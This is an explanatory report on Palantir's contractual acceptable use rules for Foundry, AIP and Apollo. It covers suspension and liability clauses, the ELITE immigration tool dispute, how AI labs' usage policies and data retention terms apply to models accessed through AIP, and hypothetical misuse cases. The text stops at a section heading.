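# Palantir's Acceptable Use Policy for Foundry, AIP and Apollo

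## What is Palantir's acceptable use policy, and where is it written?

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that sells data platforms to businesses and governments. Foundry combines an organisation's data and gives its staff tools to build applications with it. AIP, short for Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to that data and those tools. Apollo deploys and updates software across many computing environments. In a privacy whitepaper, Palantir names Foundry and AIP as flagship platforms alongside Gotham, its original product for defence and intelligence work. According to *Platform Guide*, a third-party handbook, customers do not install AIP separately because it is a layer on top of Foundry and Gotham. Palantir has listed Foundry and AIP as one service for British public bodies, at £3 million a licence.

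An acceptable use policy is the part of a supplier's terms that sets out what customers may not do with the product. Because it is part of a contract, a supplier can use it to forbid things that are legal, and a customer who does them anyway has broken the agreement and may lose access. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), ten leading AI developers all disclose which uses they permit, restrict and prohibit, and they set these rules themselves in their terms of service or model licences.

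Palantir's rules are more scattered. The closest equivalent in its standard contract is Section 4 of the Terms of Service, headed "Acceptable Use", together with the pages the contract links to. Searches by title found no separate Palantir document called "Acceptable Use Policy", and none of the full contracts compared below refers to one. One could still exist, since Palantir keeps some documents in an online trust portal, where *AIP security and privacy* directs readers for a longer set of questions and answers.

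### How the documents fit together

Palantir's Terms of Service are its standard contract for software it hosts. This report uses the copy that Palantir filed in January 2026 with the Digital Marketplace, the British government's catalogue of cloud services. The first three clauses of Section 4 concern applicable law, export controls and personal data. The fourth and last, Section 4.4, is a single sentence in which the customer promises to comply with the Use Case Restrictions at a given web address. The contract does not list the restrictions themselves.

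Some limits on use are outside Section 4. Section 5.3 has sixteen restrictions, most of which protect Palantir's software and its other customers. In Section 11, the customer warrants that it will not use the service for unauthorised or illegal purposes. Section 3.2 binds both sides to a data protection addendum on another web page, and Section 14 does the same for the AIP Addendum, which contains the additional terms for AIP.

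The Order Form records what a particular customer buys. It and any exhibits prevail over the Terms of Service where they conflict, so customers who accept the same Terms could have different use rules. For example, Section 4.2 bars a customer from using the service for activities that fall under the US arms-traffic regulations (ITAR), unless a signed document such as the Order Form allows it. An Order Form can also tighten the rules, for instance by forbidding personal data that Section 4.3 would otherwise let the customer process with care.

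It is less clear how the linked pages rank against the rest of the contract. The data protection addendum (Palantir, 2021) supplements the main agreement and has its own conflict clause. In the version that Palantir put into a UK order form, the addendum prevails over the rest of the agreement. The Terms have no such rule for the AIP Addendum. Section 14 makes it part of the contract "by reference", but the precedence clause covers only Order Forms and exhibits, and it is arguable whether an addendum counts as an exhibit. Section 4.4 lacks even the incorporation wording. An Order Form that expressly permitted a restricted use would probably still prevail, because the Use Case Restrictions bind the customer only through the Terms, and the Order Form outranks the Terms. This is an inference from the clauses, and Palantir does not state it.

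The Terms also do not settle which products they cover. They define the "Service" as whatever software-as-a-service offerings the Order Form lists. They mention Foundry only in a web address for security guidance and AIP only in connection with its addendum, and they do not mention Apollo. The filing is little help, because the service definition that Palantir (2026) submitted under the same listing number is for "Palantir Cloud Support Services", a package of professional services, customer support and platform credits. Palantir (2024) had filed Foundry and AIP together in a separate listing. The Terms are clearly written for hosted products of this kind, but only the Order Form can show that a given Foundry, AIP or Apollo customer has accepted them. Palantir has separate terms for add-on connectors, which a customer may use only with Foundry and under the same conditions as its Foundry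 subscription.

### What changed between the versions

Palantir has also sold its hosted software under a contract called the Terms and Conditions of Access. The contract was in use by August 2021, when Palantir cited it as an example in the data protection addendum.

Most copies are hard to date. One comes from a securities filing whose number places it in 2021. Law Insider, an online database of contracts, dates an Amazon marketplace version in its *Common Contracts* to 4 March 2022. Palantir's versions for Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces are nearly identical and undated. Stored copies show only that the Google version existed by July 2024 and the Microsoft version by December 2024. A version that Palantir supplied for a UK public contract has no date at all. "January 2026" is only the date of a filing, and Palantir may have written those Terms earlier. Some of the differences below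 may therefore reflect the sales channel more than the passage of time, and the older contract may still be in use on the marketplaces.

The 2021 copy has the loosest limits on who may use the software and why. It granted access for the customer's "business purposes" and allowed accounts for third parties within the scope of the Order Form. The Google, Microsoft and UK copies allow use only for "internal business purposes" and limit accounts to employees and contractors. The 2026 Terms keep the word "internal" but let an Order Form override it, and an Order Form can again allow other users, such as the staff of affiliated companies. A particular customer may have negotiated the 2021 wording, so it is weak evidence that Palantir tightened its terms generally.

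The lists of forbidden purposes can be compared from the marketplace copies onward, and there the change is larger.

| Rule | Terms and Conditions of Access (Google, Microsoft and UK copies) | Terms of Service (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, harassment, violation of privacy or constitutional rights | Barred by name in Section 11 | No longer named in the contract |
| Fraud | Section 11 | Section 5.3 |
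| Illegal use | Section 11 | Section 4.1, and a shorter warranty in Section 11 |
| Export controls and sanctions | Section 14 of the two marketplace copies | Section 4.2, with new limits on ITAR activities and controlled unclassified information |
| Guidance on personal and health data | None | Section 4.3 |
| Use Case Restrictions | None | Section 4.4, by link |
| Spam and unlawful marketing | None | Section 5.3 |
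| Penetration tests | Forbidden | Forbidden unless Palantir authorises them |
| Building similar products | Forbidden | Forbidden, along with anything that competes with Palantir's present or future products |

The only certain change in the first row is where the forbidden purposes are written. Customers on the older terms could read them in the contract they accepted, whereas customers on the 2026 Terms have to follow a link. The older contract gave discrimination and harassment as examples of "unauthorized or illegal purposes", and the 2026 Terms keep the general ban on such purposes. A customer that used Foundry to discriminate unlawfully would still breach Section 4.1. The Use Case Restrictions may also contain the old list, or a longer one.

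### The missing clause and the linked page

The January 2026 copy refers to a Section 4.5 that it doesn't contain, which points to another version of the text. Section 8.3 lists the parts of the contract that survive termination, including Section 4 "excluding Section 4.5", but Section 4 ends at 4.4. Palantir may have cut a clause and left the cross-reference behind, or copied the survival clause from a longer text. The content of 4.5 is unknown, but since it was not meant to survive termination, it perhaps dealt with something that mattered only while the service was running.

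There isn't enough evidence to conclude that Palantir quietly removed a rule about use. The UK copy of the older contract has a similar error, with a list of surviving sections that goes up to 15 when the contract has only 14. Law Insider's *Common use of Service Access Clause in Contracts* collects several other, undated versions of the Terms of Service in which access depends on a condition in Section 8.4. In the 2026 copy, that section is about suspending the service, and the access clause has no such condition. One of the undated versions also extends to "personal" business purposes. Because the versions differ, a citation to "Palantir's Terms of Service" is ambiguous unless it identifies the copy.

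It is unclear whether Palantir can change the Use Case Restrictions on its own. Section 14 of the 2026 Terms requires any amendment to be in a written document signed by both parties. But the restrictions are on a web page linked from Section 4.4, which doesn't cover changes to that page.

The wording gives the customer a decent case that Palantir cannot change the restrictions on its own. In Section 1.5 Palantir reserved the right to update its technical documentation "at Palantir's sole discretion", but it reserved no such right for the restrictions. The Google and Microsoft copies support this reading, because they let Palantir change the agreement by posting a notice, while the 2026 Terms and the UK copy do not. Under the Google and Microsoft copies, most changes take effect after thirty days, and continued use counts as consent. A customer whom a change seriously harms can object within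 sixty days and keep the old terms until its current subscription ends. These copies also require signed amendments, a contradiction that Palantir did not resolve.

Palantir could respond that the customer promised to comply with the restrictions "available at" a web address, which can be read as whatever text is posted there on the day of use. On that reading, changing the page does not amend the contract. Section 4.4 does not include the usual phrase "as updated from time to time", which would have removed any doubt.

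The customer's reading seems better, at least for a change that removes a use the customer already had when it signed. But the contract leaves the question open, and a public ruling is unlikely because Section 13 sends disputes to private arbitration in New York or London. A cautious customer would save a dated copy of the page at signing, or attach the restrictions to its Order Form, where they would take precedence over the Terms.

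### Software on the customer's own machines

The Terms of Service cover software that Palantir runs in the cloud. The main exception is a small program that the customer installs locally to connect its data. Palantir uses other contracts for customers that run the platform itself on their own servers. One is the License and Services Agreement, which Palantir offers to US government bodies through the distributor Carahsoft. This agreement is also undated, and the stored copy is from July 2025.

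This agreement covers both customer hosting and cloud hosting. If the order specifies customer hosting, the agency gets a licence to install and run the software, sometimes for a set number of server cores. If it specifies cloud hosting, Palantir gives access to a single instance. The restrictions on use are the same in either case, so which rules apply depends on the choice of contract rather than just on where the software runs. Law Insider has UK framework licences from July 2020 and May 2022 that also cover customers who "licence or access" the products.

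The federal licence resembles the older hosted terms more than the 2026 ones in the purposes it forbids. Its Section 12.2 has nearly the same list as the older terms, beginning with discrimination and harassment, and bars "improper" purposes as well as unauthorised and illegal ones. It contains no link to the Use Case Restrictions or the AIP Addendum. It limits the agency to the purposes named in its order, and the agency may not extend the licence to others. The 2026 hosted Terms allow use for internal business purposes, unless the Order Form or one of the restrictions narrows them.

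The licence can also be perpetual if the order provides for it, and Palantir and the agency must both sign any amendment. An agency with such a licence keeps the list of forbidden purposes it accepted at the start, even if Palantir later publishes a different list for its cloud customers.

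## What may customers not do, and what happens if they do?

Section 4 of Palantir's January 2026 Terms of Service prohibits few specific uses. Most of it makes customers responsible for following the rules in statutes, export regulations, a page of security guidance and the Use Case Restrictions. Neither Section 4 nor the longer list in Section 5.3 mentions surveillance or policing, and they address weapons only by reference to the US arms-traffic regulations. Any wider limit on those uses would have to be in one of the linked pages or the customer's Order Form.

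### Law, exports and personal data

Section 4.1 prohibits customers from using the service in ways that violate applicable US law or the law of any place where the customer, its data, or anyone identifiable from that data is located. A retailer in France that stores records about shoppers in Brazil on a server in Ireland would therefore have to consider at least French, Brazilian and Irish law as well as US law. The clause makes compliance solely the customer's responsibility. In Section 14, Palantir promises to follow the laws that govern it as a supplier. Unless an Order Form provides otherwise, that promise applies "without regard to Customer's specific utilization of the Service", so it does not guarantee that a particular use is legal.

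Section 4.2 covers export controls and sanctions. Export controls govern which goods, software and technical information may leave a country or reach foreigners, and sanctions forbid dealings with listed countries, companies and people. The US Commerce Department's export rules cover Palantir's service as encryption software. The customer declares that it is not on any US list of restricted users and that listed parties do not own or control half or more of it. If the customer becomes subject to such restrictions, it must tell Palantir immediately.

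The same clause contains the ban on activities under ITAR, the State Department's rules on military equipment, services and technical data. Unless a signed document allows it, a customer also may not load, access or send Controlled Unclassified Information, which is not secret but must be protected under US law or government policy. These bans are odd for a defence supplier. They probably exist because both kinds of data need special handling that a standard cloud account may not provide, and because Palantir's military customers can negotiate their own terms. The ITAR ban would not stop a foreign arms maker from planning production in Foundry if its work fell outside ITAR.

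Section 4.3 covers personal data and "protected health information", the American legal term for identifiable medical records held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Customers that process either must follow the relevant guidance in Foundry's security documentation, which makes that technical advice contractually binding. Customers also warrant in Section 11 that they have given the notices and obtained the consents that the law requires.

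The Use Case Restrictions probably contain the fullest list of forbidden purposes. The page linked from Section 4.4 did not open and searches found no other copy, so this section omits the list. The omission matters because the penalties below apply to all of Section 4, so a customer that ignored one of the restrictions would face the same contractual consequences as one that broke sanctions law.

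### The sixteen restrictions in Section 5.3

Section 5.3 is more specific. The customer must obey its restrictions and must not allow any third party to break them.

| What the restriction protects | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|
| Security of the service | Gain unauthorised access or get round security measures; disrupt the service; send malicious code through it; run penetration tests (simulated attacks) without Palantir's permission |
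| Other customers | Try to reach their data; impair their use of the service |
| Palantir's intellectual property and competitive position | Reverse-engineer the software; display or copy its code; copy or modify the technology; build it into another product; use the service for a third party's benefit; use the technology to create competing or similar products; remove copyright and other notices |
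| People outside the contract | Commit or advance fraud or misrepresentation; send spam or unlawful marketing |
| No single interest | Use the service for any purpose that the agreement does not expressly permit |

Seven of the sixteen prohibitions protect Palantir's own property and business, and only two protect outsiders. The ban on similar products is especially broad. It covers a customer that merely views Palantir's technology to design something with similar functions, even if the customer never sells the result. A bank whose engineers studied Foundry and then built an in-house replacement could be in breach.

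The final row is probably less strict than it looks. It forbids everything Palantir has not permitted, but Section 2.1 permits use for the customer's "internal business purposes", which covers most of what an organisation does for itself. The row is more likely to stop a consultancy from running analyses for its clients, which the ban on third-party use already covers, than to stop a company from monitoring its own staff.

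### Suspension, termination and liability

Palantir's quickest remedy is suspension. Under Section 8.4, it may cut off all or part of a customer's access if it "reasonably determines or suspects" that the customer's use violates the law or a material term of the agreement, including Sections 4 and 5.3. Palantir must give notice, but it can do so at the same time as it cuts access. The clause sets no maximum length for a suspension and no procedure for contesting one.

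Palantir may also suspend a customer whose use risks material harm to Palantir or its other customers. Harm to the public is not a separate ground, so Palantir could suspend a customer for it only if the use also broke the law or the contract. Palantir does not have to suspend a customer, even if it knows about a breach.

Termination takes longer because the side in breach first gets thirty days from written notice to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the other side may end the agreement, provided the breach is material, meaning roughly that it affects the substance of the deal. A customer terminated for its own breach can ask for another thirty days of access to retrieve its data. Palantir does not refund that customer's prepaid fees, but it does refund a customer that terminates over Palantir's breach.

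A customer in breach can also lose some of its legal protection. Palantir warrants that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, but the warranty does not cover a fault to the extent that a violation of Section 4 caused it. Palantir also indemnifies customers against claims that its software infringes intellectual property, meaning that it bears their legal costs and damages. The indemnity does not cover use that violates Section 4 or use during a suspension.

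The customer also indemnifies Palantir, which could lead to the largest bills. If a third party sues Palantir because a customer breached Section 4 or 5.3, Section 9.2 requires the customer to defend the case and pay the costs and any damages. Section 12 ordinarily caps each side's liability to the other at twelve months' fees or $100,000, whichever is greater, but it exempts obligations under Sections 5 and 9, so the indemnity has no cap.

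Section 4 is not exempt from the cap, so the cap applies to a direct claim by Palantir over a breach of acceptable use, though not to one over copied code. In that respect, the contract protects Palantir's software better than its rules about use. Section 12 narrows the difference because it separately excludes lost profits and damage to reputation, with no exception for Section 5.

People harmed by a customer's use have no rights under the contract, because Section 14 rules out third-party beneficiaries. They cannot enforce Section 4 and would have to sue under the general law.

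British public bodies may be in a stronger position than other customers because they often buy cloud software through G-Cloud, a government framework with its own standard contract. In a 2024 example on Contracts Finder, the government's register of public contracts, the supplier may suspend the service only if the buyer has failed to pay undisputed bills. If a clause like that took precedence over Section 8.4, Palantir could not suspend a public body's service on suspicion of misuse. The buyer in the example must also defend the supplier against claims that the buyer's use was illegal, subject to a limit on liability.

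### An invented breach

If a British lender used Foundry to build a credit score that marked applicants down for their ethnic origin, it would breach Section 4.1 and its warranty in Section 11, because British law forbids this. It might also breach the Use Case Restrictions.

Suppose Palantir reads a news story revealing that a lender's scoring application uses ethnic origin. Palantir now has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so it can disable the application or the lender's whole account and send notice the same day. It also sends written notice of a material breach. If the lender removes ethnic origin from the score and corrects its past decisions within thirty days, Palantir probably cannot terminate the contract. If the lender only promises a review, Palantir can terminate and keep the prepaid fees.

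Some rejected applicants then sue both companies. The lender has to pay for Palantir's defence and for any damages that a court finally awards against Palantir, even if the total is far above $2 million. But if Palantir spends money on its own investigation and claims it back as damages for the breach of Section 4, the $2 million cap applies. If the lender contests any of this, the two companies have sixty days to discuss it in good faith before the dispute goes to arbitration in London. The suspension can continue throughout.

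Everything in this example depends on the journalist. Without the story, Palantir might never have learned what the score did.

### Who watches for misuse

The customer has the main duty to monitor use. Section 3.1 makes it responsible for monitoring its accounts and for all activity on them, including any breach by its users. If it learns of unauthorised use, it must deactivate the account at once and notify Palantir. This arrangement suits cases such as an employee looking up a neighbour's records. It is much less effective when the misuse is the organisation's own policy, as it was at the lender, because the people responsible for reporting the breach are the ones who ordered it.

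Under Section 2.4, Palantir may collect data about how customers use the service in order to provide, secure, support and improve it. Securing the service plainly covers searching for intruders, but the listed reasons do not include checking for forbidden purposes. Palantir keeps security records, which can include usernames and search queries, for two years after a contract ends. The Terms give it no express right to audit what a customer does. The outside companies whose language models AIP calls cannot check for forbidden purposes either, because Palantir tells customers that those companies' staff have no access to prompts or answers.

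Palantir defends this restraint in its undated human rights policy by citing "legal, ethical and privacy limitations" on its ability to monitor all customer actions or use data that customers own. The argument has some force, because a hospital or bank would have good reason to object if its software supplier searched its files for violations, and such searches would also create a privacy risk.

The policy relies on other safeguards. Palantir builds privacy controls into its products, vets customers before work begins and reviews new uses by existing customers. It also has criteria for the industries it will work in, countries where it will not operate, and limits on what it will build in certain situations, but the policy does not list any of these. Palantir restated this approach in a response to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct.

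When Palantir learns of alleged misuse, it promises to "explore using every means at our disposal", including contract provisions and termination. This commits Palantir only to consider acting. People outside the company can report concerns to a dedicated email address. The policy's commitments bind Palantir and its staff. Palantir expressly does not extend them to customers, although it expects customers to respect human rights.

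Palantir has given few details of how these safeguards have worked. The policy mentions opportunities that Palantir walked away from, and in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values. Neither document names a customer that Palantir refused, suspended or dropped. Enforcement could also happen without becoming public, because arbitration keeps disputes private and a party that asks a court for an urgent order must try to have the filing sealed.

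### The dispute over ELITE

Critics, including a business and human rights centre at New York University's Stern School, doubt that vetting and internal review are enough, especially for government customers. In *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* (2025), the centre called on Palantir to assess human rights risks before and during its government work, define permissible and impermissible uses in its contracts, audit how customers use its tools, and publish more about all of this. It also suggested technical controls to block or flag prohibited uses, such as racial profiling with predictive analytics.

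The 2026 Terms partly provide the contractual limits, since they link to restricted uses and include a right to terminate. NYU Stern wanted the restrictions to match human rights standards, but nobody can judge whether they do without the text. The Terms offer almost nothing on audits.

One specific dispute concerns ELITE, a tool that Palantir supplies to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants. EFF asked Palantir how its work for ICE fitted its human rights commitments. In its reply of 6 March 2026, Palantir described ELITE as a way to find the likely addresses of specific people, "such as those with final orders of removal or with high severity criminal charges". It denied that the tool was meant to pick out places where many potential detainees might live. Palantir said its own role was to integrate data, including information that shows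 when ICE may not remove someone.

EFF answered by citing sworn testimony in Oregon that ICE agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps, and that the system drew on many sources, including data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. EFF also cited a leaked user guide for "Special Operations", with instructions for operators to switch off filters so that the tool displays every target in a dataset.

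Palantir and EFF partly describe different things. Palantir mostly describes what the tool is for, whereas the testimony is about what agents did with it. Palantir's description also covers more people than its two examples suggest, because it includes any known foreign national who meets the criteria for removal. A tool that finds addresses for so large a group could also show agents where many of them live, whatever its purpose. The leaked guide supports EFF on this point, if it is genuine. It is weaker evidence about scale, since the quoted instruction does not show how many people a Special Operations dataset contains or how ICE selected them.

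It is harder to say whether any of this would break an acceptable use rule, because neither Palantir nor EFF identifies the terms that bind ICE, and a federal agency may well have the separate government licence. If ICE were on the standard Terms, the main question under Section 4.1 would be whether it used the data lawfully. Palantir says that any sharing it facilitates between departments follows the law, including the Privacy Act, which governs how federal agencies handle personal records. It acknowledges there may be limited sharing between parts of the health department and ICE. EFF objects that Palantir has not identified a specific legal basis for using Medicaid data in this way.

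More broadly, EFF argues that legality is the wrong test. Amnesty International (2025) had already written to Palantir that a company's responsibility for human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws". Palantir accepts much of this in principle, and describes its legal duties as the minimum for its risk assessments. But it argues that it can do more good by working with institutions whose tasks conflict with some rights than by avoiding them. EFF thinks Palantir would end the ICE contract if it applied its own commitments fairly.

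The two also disagree about audit logs. Palantir points out that its platforms keep an indelible record of every interaction that investigators can use to look into abuse. EFF replies that logs protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and then changes the software, the customer's access or the contract. This seems right, so it matters who reviews the logs. Palantir's human rights policy describes its auditing features as serving the customer's own data protection officers, which for ELITE would mean officials inside the government whose conduct is in dispute.

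EFF also asked which reports of misuse Palantir had received, what it changed in response, and how quickly. Palantir gave no examples in its letter, saying that contracts and security requirements restrict how specific it can be. EFF also wanted to know how often Palantir reviews its ICE contracts, who reviews them and what prompts a review. Palantir could answer those questions without describing any operations, even though some of its work for ICE probably has to stay confidential.

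## How do the rules apply to the language models in AIP?

Most of the language models in AIP come from other companies, which have their own usage rules. Palantir lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Customers can also connect their own models or accounts.

A company other than the developer often runs the model. AIP can reach Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or Google Vertex, which are cloud services that run models for other businesses. Palantir also hosts some models itself, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which their developers have released for anyone to download.

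### From the user to the model and back

When an analyst asks an AIP chatbot to summarise a contract, the application combines the question and the relevant text into a prompt, which Foundry sends to a model. Palantir's *LLM-provider compatible APIs* describes this stage for developers who call models from their own code. These developers send the request to a Foundry address in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, with a Foundry access token. Foundry forwards it only to a provider that the customer has enabled. It also limits the rate of requests and enforces any requirement to keep the data in a region such as the EU. The model's answer returns through Foundry to the application. If Palantir hosts the model, no outside model provider receives the prompt.

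These checks control where data goes and how much a customer uses. Palantir does not describe any check at this stage on what a request is for. AIP has "purpose-based" access controls, but they restrict which data a person or automated agent can reach, and they work only as well as they are configured.

### The AIP Addendum and the ethics principles

Palantir's Terms of Service make the AIP Addendum binding, but the link to it did not open and searches found no other copy. It is therefore unknown whether the Addendum prohibits particular uses, requires human review, or makes customers follow the model providers' terms.

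The main contract does have rules that affect what models produce. Its definition of Customer Data includes "analytical outputs" and content users create with the service, which probably covers a model's answers. Section 3.2 makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy, content and legality of that data. Under Section 10.2, Palantir is not liable for conclusions customers draw from using the service or actions they take. So if a company acts on a false answer from a model, it generally can't recover the loss from Palantir. The Terms do not mention human review.

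Palantir can also add duties through its documentation, which customers must follow under Section 2.1 and which Palantir can update at will. For example, on the page that lists AIP's models, Palantir tells customers to notify people before deploying an application that records or transcribes speech, and to obtain consent where the law requires it. If that page counts as "technical documentation", a customer that ignored these instructions would breach its contract as well as any applicable law on recording.

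The seven principles of AI ethics that Palantir publishes alongside its answers on AIP security are different. Palantir commits itself to:

1. focus on the whole system and not only its component tools;
2. acknowledge the limits of technology;
3. not solve problems that shouldn't be solved;
4. follow sound methods in data science;
5. keep AI responsible, accountable and oriented towards humans;
6. involve many stakeholders;
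7. ensure technical, governance and cultural awareness.

Customers have no duty to follow these principles. The Terms do not mention them, and Section 14 makes the written agreement the complete agreement between the two sides. A customer that used AIP on a problem that "shouldn't be solved" would not be in breach unless another rule forbade that use. Palantir could still cite the principle as a reason to decline the work.

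### Switching a model on

According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, AIP is on by default in new "enrollments", Palantir's word for a customer's installation, but customers with enrollments from before 2024 may have to turn it on. Administrators can limit AIP to particular groups of users or organisations within the enrollment.

Each family of models also has its own setting. An "enabled" family is ready for use. A "disabled" family is available, but an administrator must first accept its terms and conditions. A "disallowed" family is unavailable for legal, geographical or infrastructure reasons, and the customer has to ask Palantir Support about it. Experimental models need an additional setting turned on.

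Palantir does not reproduce the terms in this documentation. They could be a lab's usage policy, a cloud provider's conditions, Palantir's own rules or some mixture. Once an administrator has enabled a subprocessor (an outside company that handles data for Palantir), Palantir may enable more model families under the terms already accepted. A company that approved one model for a narrow task could later find that its staff have access to a much more capable one.

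Whether an administrator's click binds the customer is also open to argument. Since both parties must sign any amendment, a customer could object that an engineer with the right account cannot add duties to a contract its directors signed. The objection would be weaker if the terms formed a separate agreement with a model provider, or if the AIP Addendum provided for them. If the customer later disables a model family, every workflow that relies on it breaks.

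### Does a lab's usage policy bind the customer?

Customers who use Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and their users, clearly must follow Anthropic's Usage Policy. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms, dated 18 August 2025. Anthropic is the seller, and anyone who uses its models there agrees to those terms. The customer must answer reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the policy. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, the customer must defend the case and pay any judgment.

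Bedrock does not handle every model this way. Amazon itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models and attaches their licences as additional terms.

Palantir's contracts with model providers are not public, and it may have arranged things differently again. Its Terms of Service distinguish "Third Party Services", which are outside services that Palantir uses to provide its own product, from "Third Party Content", which includes outside services that the customer chooses to connect under its own agreement with the third party. If a company links its own Anthropic account to AIP, that service fits the second definition, and Anthropic's policy binds the company directly. The models that Palantir supplies fit the first definition better.

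For those models, the lab's customer is probably Palantir. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include a customer's own customers among its "Users", so a company that used Claude through AIP would then be one of Palantir's Users. Palantir would be responsible to Anthropic for what the company did, but the company would have made no commitments to Anthropic unless the terms its administrator accepted included some. This is an inference from a standard contract, and Palantir has probably negotiated its own.

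If the inference is right, Anthropic could enforce its policy only through Palantir. It could suspend part or all of Palantir's access, but that might also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. It would more likely ask Palantir to deal with the customer that broke the policy. A developer has even less control over a model that Palantir hosts itself. The model's licence may restrict how it is used, but the developer cannot switch the model off.

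### Data retention and who can detect misuse

Palantir tells AIP customers that outside providers' staff have no access to prompts and answers. It also says the providers do not train on this data and discard it as soon as the model has answered. Palantir says it obtains technical and contractual guarantees of this before it offers a new model.

"Immediately discarded" is probably a slight simplification. Palantir's documentation describes how developers can benefit from prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its work on text it processed recently. This requires some form of the text to remain available between requests. Palantir says it enables only features compatible with zero data retention, so it presumably considers a short-lived cache acceptable.

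These guarantees make it hard for providers to detect misuse by AIP customers, although this is an inference and not something Palantir says. A provider might still filter each prompt automatically as it arrives, and the model might refuse a request, but these safeguards work best when a single request is obviously harmful. A request for one person's likely address looks like office work, but ten thousand such requests may be a surveillance programme. Without records, a provider can't easily find such a pattern or investigate a complaint made a month later.

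The audit logs are in the customer's installation. According to Palantir's *AIP architecture*, they cover the actions of both people and AI agents, and customers can trace a chain of automated steps. Palantir runs the infrastructure, but Section 5.1 of the Terms lets it process Customer Data only to provide the service and related professional services. This gives Palantir no better basis for policing prompts than its right to collect usage data does. The customer therefore has by far the best evidence of how it uses a model, and the lab that wrote the usage policy has the least.

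In June 2026, to keep more evidence, Anthropic required prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 to be stored for at least 30 days, or longer for safety investigations or where the law demanded it. The rule also applied on outside cloud platforms, so a company could not avoid it by choosing another host. The change covered only Anthropic's "Mythos-class" models and future models of similar ability.

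Palantir could not have offered Fable 5 on those terms without breaking its promise to AIP customers. Its model list includes Claude Opus 5.5 but no Fable or Mythos model. The retention rule may be why, but Palantir does not give a reason.

The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* made the disagreement public in September. The companies feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their customers' intellectual property. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they did not train on customer data by default. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day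 rule to guard against "complex and novel attacks".

Palantir wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before making Anthropic's models available in its software, according to one person familiar with the discussions. AIP lists many Claude models, so the demand may have applied only to the newest ones, or it may have been about whether Anthropic could withdraw guarantees it had already given.

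Reports differ on whether Palantir got the guarantee. Reuters reported only that Palantir had pressed for it. A brief Chinese item published the same day, TMTPost's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型*, reported that Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to give it for all models.

Anthropic has since dropped its data retention requirement, at least in part. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise Pushback* describes a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until then. Anthropic says the new system protects privacy as fully as zero retention and is still state-of-the-art at preventing hostile use. The second claim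 may be true of outside attackers who take over a customer's account, because the customer would want to help catch them. It is less reassuring if the customer misuses the model, because the customer also controls the evidence.

### Ranking job applicants with Claude

Suppose a retailer uses Claude Opus 5.5 in AIP to score 5,000 applications for trainee posts, and its recruiters interview the top 200. Palantir supplies the model through Amazon Bedrock. The retailer would have to consider several layers of rules.

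| Layer | What it covers | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, discrimination and privacy law | How the retailer treats applicants and their data | Regulators, courts and, in many places, the applicants |
| Palantir's Terms of Service and the Order Form | Legal use, personal data and any limits agreed for this customer | Palantir, including by suspension |
| Use Case Restrictions | Unknown, but could include hiring | Palantir |
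| AIP Addendum | Unknown, but could include automated decisions | Palantir |
| Terms accepted when enabling Claude | Unknown | Palantir or a model provider, depending on whose terms they are |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy | Permitted uses of Claude | Anthropic, against the retailer if it agreed to the policy and otherwise probably through Palantir |
| Amazon's terms for Bedrock | Use of the cloud service | Amazon, against whoever holds the account, probably Palantir |
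| The retailer's own rules | Who may use the tool and who checks its scores | The retailer |

Now suppose Claude marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and as a result far fewer women than men get interviews. Each score looks reasonable on its own, so a filter on individual prompts would probably miss the problem. The retailer could find it by comparing men's and women's scores, if it records applicants' sex, but an applicant would see only a rejection.

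If a regulator exposed the practice, Palantir would have the same remedies against the retailer as against the lender in the earlier example. Anthropic could ask its own customer for information, but if that customer is Palantir, Anthropic might have no direct claim on the retailer.

Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's answers suit the task and where human review is appropriate. The retailer can therefore decide whether a recruiter ever reads the other 4,800 applications, unless the law, the Usage Policy or one of the unseen documents requires more.

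## How do the rules compare with the AI labs' usage policies, and which apply to military work?

For the retailer's hiring tool, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires more than Palantir's Terms of Service do. It treats ranking or rejecting job candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the power to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before the retailer acts on it. The retailer must also tell applicants that it used AI. If it rejected 4,800 applicants on Claude's scores alone, it would break the review requirement, provided the policy bound it. Anthropic means the policy to cover such companies, since it lists customers of "authorized resellers" and the end users of products that integrate Claude. But whether a particular AIP customer has agreed to the policy depends on the terms its administrator accepted.

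### The published rules side by side

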